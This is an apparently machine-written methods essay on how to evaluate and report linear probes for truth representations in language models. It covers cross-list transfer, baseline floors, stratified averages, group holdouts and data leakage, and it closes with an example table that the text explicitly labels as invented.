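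Transfer between lists is much better evidence. Probes trained on number comparisons were right 97% of the time about whether a Spanish word had been translated correctly, for the two larger Llama 2 models, and the wording of number comparisons could not have helped them. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated city statements did similarly well on negated translations.

Other transfers failed. A wording classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the same cue indicated the opposite label. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe was right only 7% of the time. Marks and Tegmark had found opposite directions for these two lists in that model, but a probe that had learned only the size of the first number would produce the same reversal. The 70-billion-parameter model's probe was right 55% of the time, close to chance, though a constant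 shift in its scores could explain this. Trained only on affirmative city statements, the 70-billion-parameter model's probe classified 37% of the negated ones correctly.

These results strengthen the case for a truth direction that covers several subjects, if the training statements are varied enough. But the statements are about well-known facts, so the recheck provides no evidence that the direction works where text is scarce.

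The last two rows come from probes that Chen, Wu and colleagues reported in 2024 as evidence that a chatbot forms a representation of its user. Models wrote the conversations while playing users of a given age or education, so the wording itself revealed these traits. Garg concludes that the scores can neither establish nor rule out such a representation. With floors of 0.92 to 0.98, a difference of one or two points greatly changes the share of headroom, so the raw scores are more informative.

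The shares for language models are approximate. Setting the ceiling to 1 makes them too low if the true ceiling is lower. A better predictor from the same text would raise the floor, which could lower the shares further.

### Averages over strata and a group holdout

For G strata with scores s(g) and item counts n(g), the two averages are

item-weighted average = Σ n(g)s(g) / Σ n(g)

equal-weight average = Σ s(g) / G

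The item-weighted average describes performance on the test set as the researcher assembled it. The equal-weight average gives a stratum of 40 obscure villages as much influence as one of 1,000 famous cities. It also depends on the boundaries between strata, since splitting the famous cities into two strata would make the probe look more accurate. For places, both averages should use errors in kilometres instead of R².

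The worst stratum matters most to someone who wants to use the probe as a monitor, but its measured score tends to be lower than the probe's true accuracy there. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 0.70 in each of ten strata, with 40 test items in each. The lowest of the ten measured scores will average around 0.59 by chance alone. A researcher can check whether a low score is due to chance by testing that stratum again on new items.

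The group holdout tests whether the probe generalizes to groups outside its training set. To avoid testing extrapolation instead, researchers should hold out a group with neighbours on several sides, such as a country in the middle of a continent or a century in the middle of the timeline.

Related items can leak across such splits. Qiu first separated question templates within each difficulty level, but later found that 28 to 37 of the roughly 35 original questions behind one half of the data were also in the other half. The same leak could occur if a researcher holds out Khmer but leaves English translations of the Khmer test statements in the training set.

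### Objections to stratified reporting

Any boundary between density bands is arbitrary, since a town with 990 mentions barely differs from one with 1,010. Researchers can repeat the analysis with different boundaries, or plot each item's error against the logarithm of its mention count. If they publish the prediction for each item, others can choose their own boundaries.

Stratifying is harder when the failures may fall in a group that no recorded label identifies. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) criticizes medical tests that divide patients only by recorded attributes for this reason. Reading the largest errors in each stratum, as the radiologist did with the X-rays, might show that a probe fails mainly on villages named after saints. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried automatic clustering, which largely separated X-rays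 with drains from those without but found little in a set of bone X-rays.

Scores for small groups are noisy, so some researchers leave them out. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) required at least 100 items per group, which left many combinations of groups without a result. Herlihy and colleagues object to dropping small groups or merging them into "other", because harm to those groups then goes unnoticed. If a small group's score is reported with a wide interval, readers can at least see that nobody yet knows how well the probe works for that group.

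Testing many strata also produces false alarms. With ten independent strata, the chance that at least one 95% interval misses the true score is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Wider intervals solve this but make each estimate less precise. For 40 items and an accuracy of 0.70, the interval grows from ±0.14 to ±0.20. It is often better to choose one comparison in advance, such as whether accuracy falls as counts fall, and treat differences between individual strata as hypotheses to test later.

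Most of the extra work is in labelling. A breakdown uses predictions the researcher already has, and computing Garg's floors requires only the published inputs, labels and splits. Gazetteers already list coordinates for obscure towns, but checking true and false statements in Twi requires Twi speakers. Researchers who can't get such labels can still narrow their claim to the languages they tested.

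### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher trains a linear probe to classify statements such as "The town of X is in Y" as true or false, and groups the towns by how often their names appear in the model's open training corpus. Each town has one true and one false statement, both on the same side of the train-test split. The intervals come from resampling countries, and the baseline is a classifier given only the wording.

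| Mentions in corpus | Training / test statements | Countries in test | Accuracy | 95% interval | Floor | Ceiling | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | 4,000 / 1,000 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.93–0.97 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 2,000 / 500 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 100–1,000 | 800 / 200 | 40 | 0.78 | 0.72–0.84 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Under 100 | 160 / 40 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.45–0.75 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.10 |

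The item-weighted average is 0.91, the equal-weight average is 0.81, and the worst stratum scores 0.60. The ceiling in the last row is 0.96 because 8% of its statements contain a name shared by towns in several countries, and even a perfect predictor would have to guess on those. Leaving all West African towns out of the probe's training set lowers its accuracy on 120 statements about them from 0.83 to 0.80. That is a difference of four statements, which could be chance.

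The researcher could report the results in the table as follows: "A linear probe separates true from false statements about which country a town is in, with an accuracy of 0.95 for towns with more than 10,000 mentions in the training text and 0.78 for those with 100 to 1,000. For towns with fewer than 100 mentions, 40 test statements were too few to show whether the probe does better than a classifier given only the wording." From the average of 0.91 alone, the researcher might have written, "The model represents the truth of statements about the world's towns," which claims more than the table supports.
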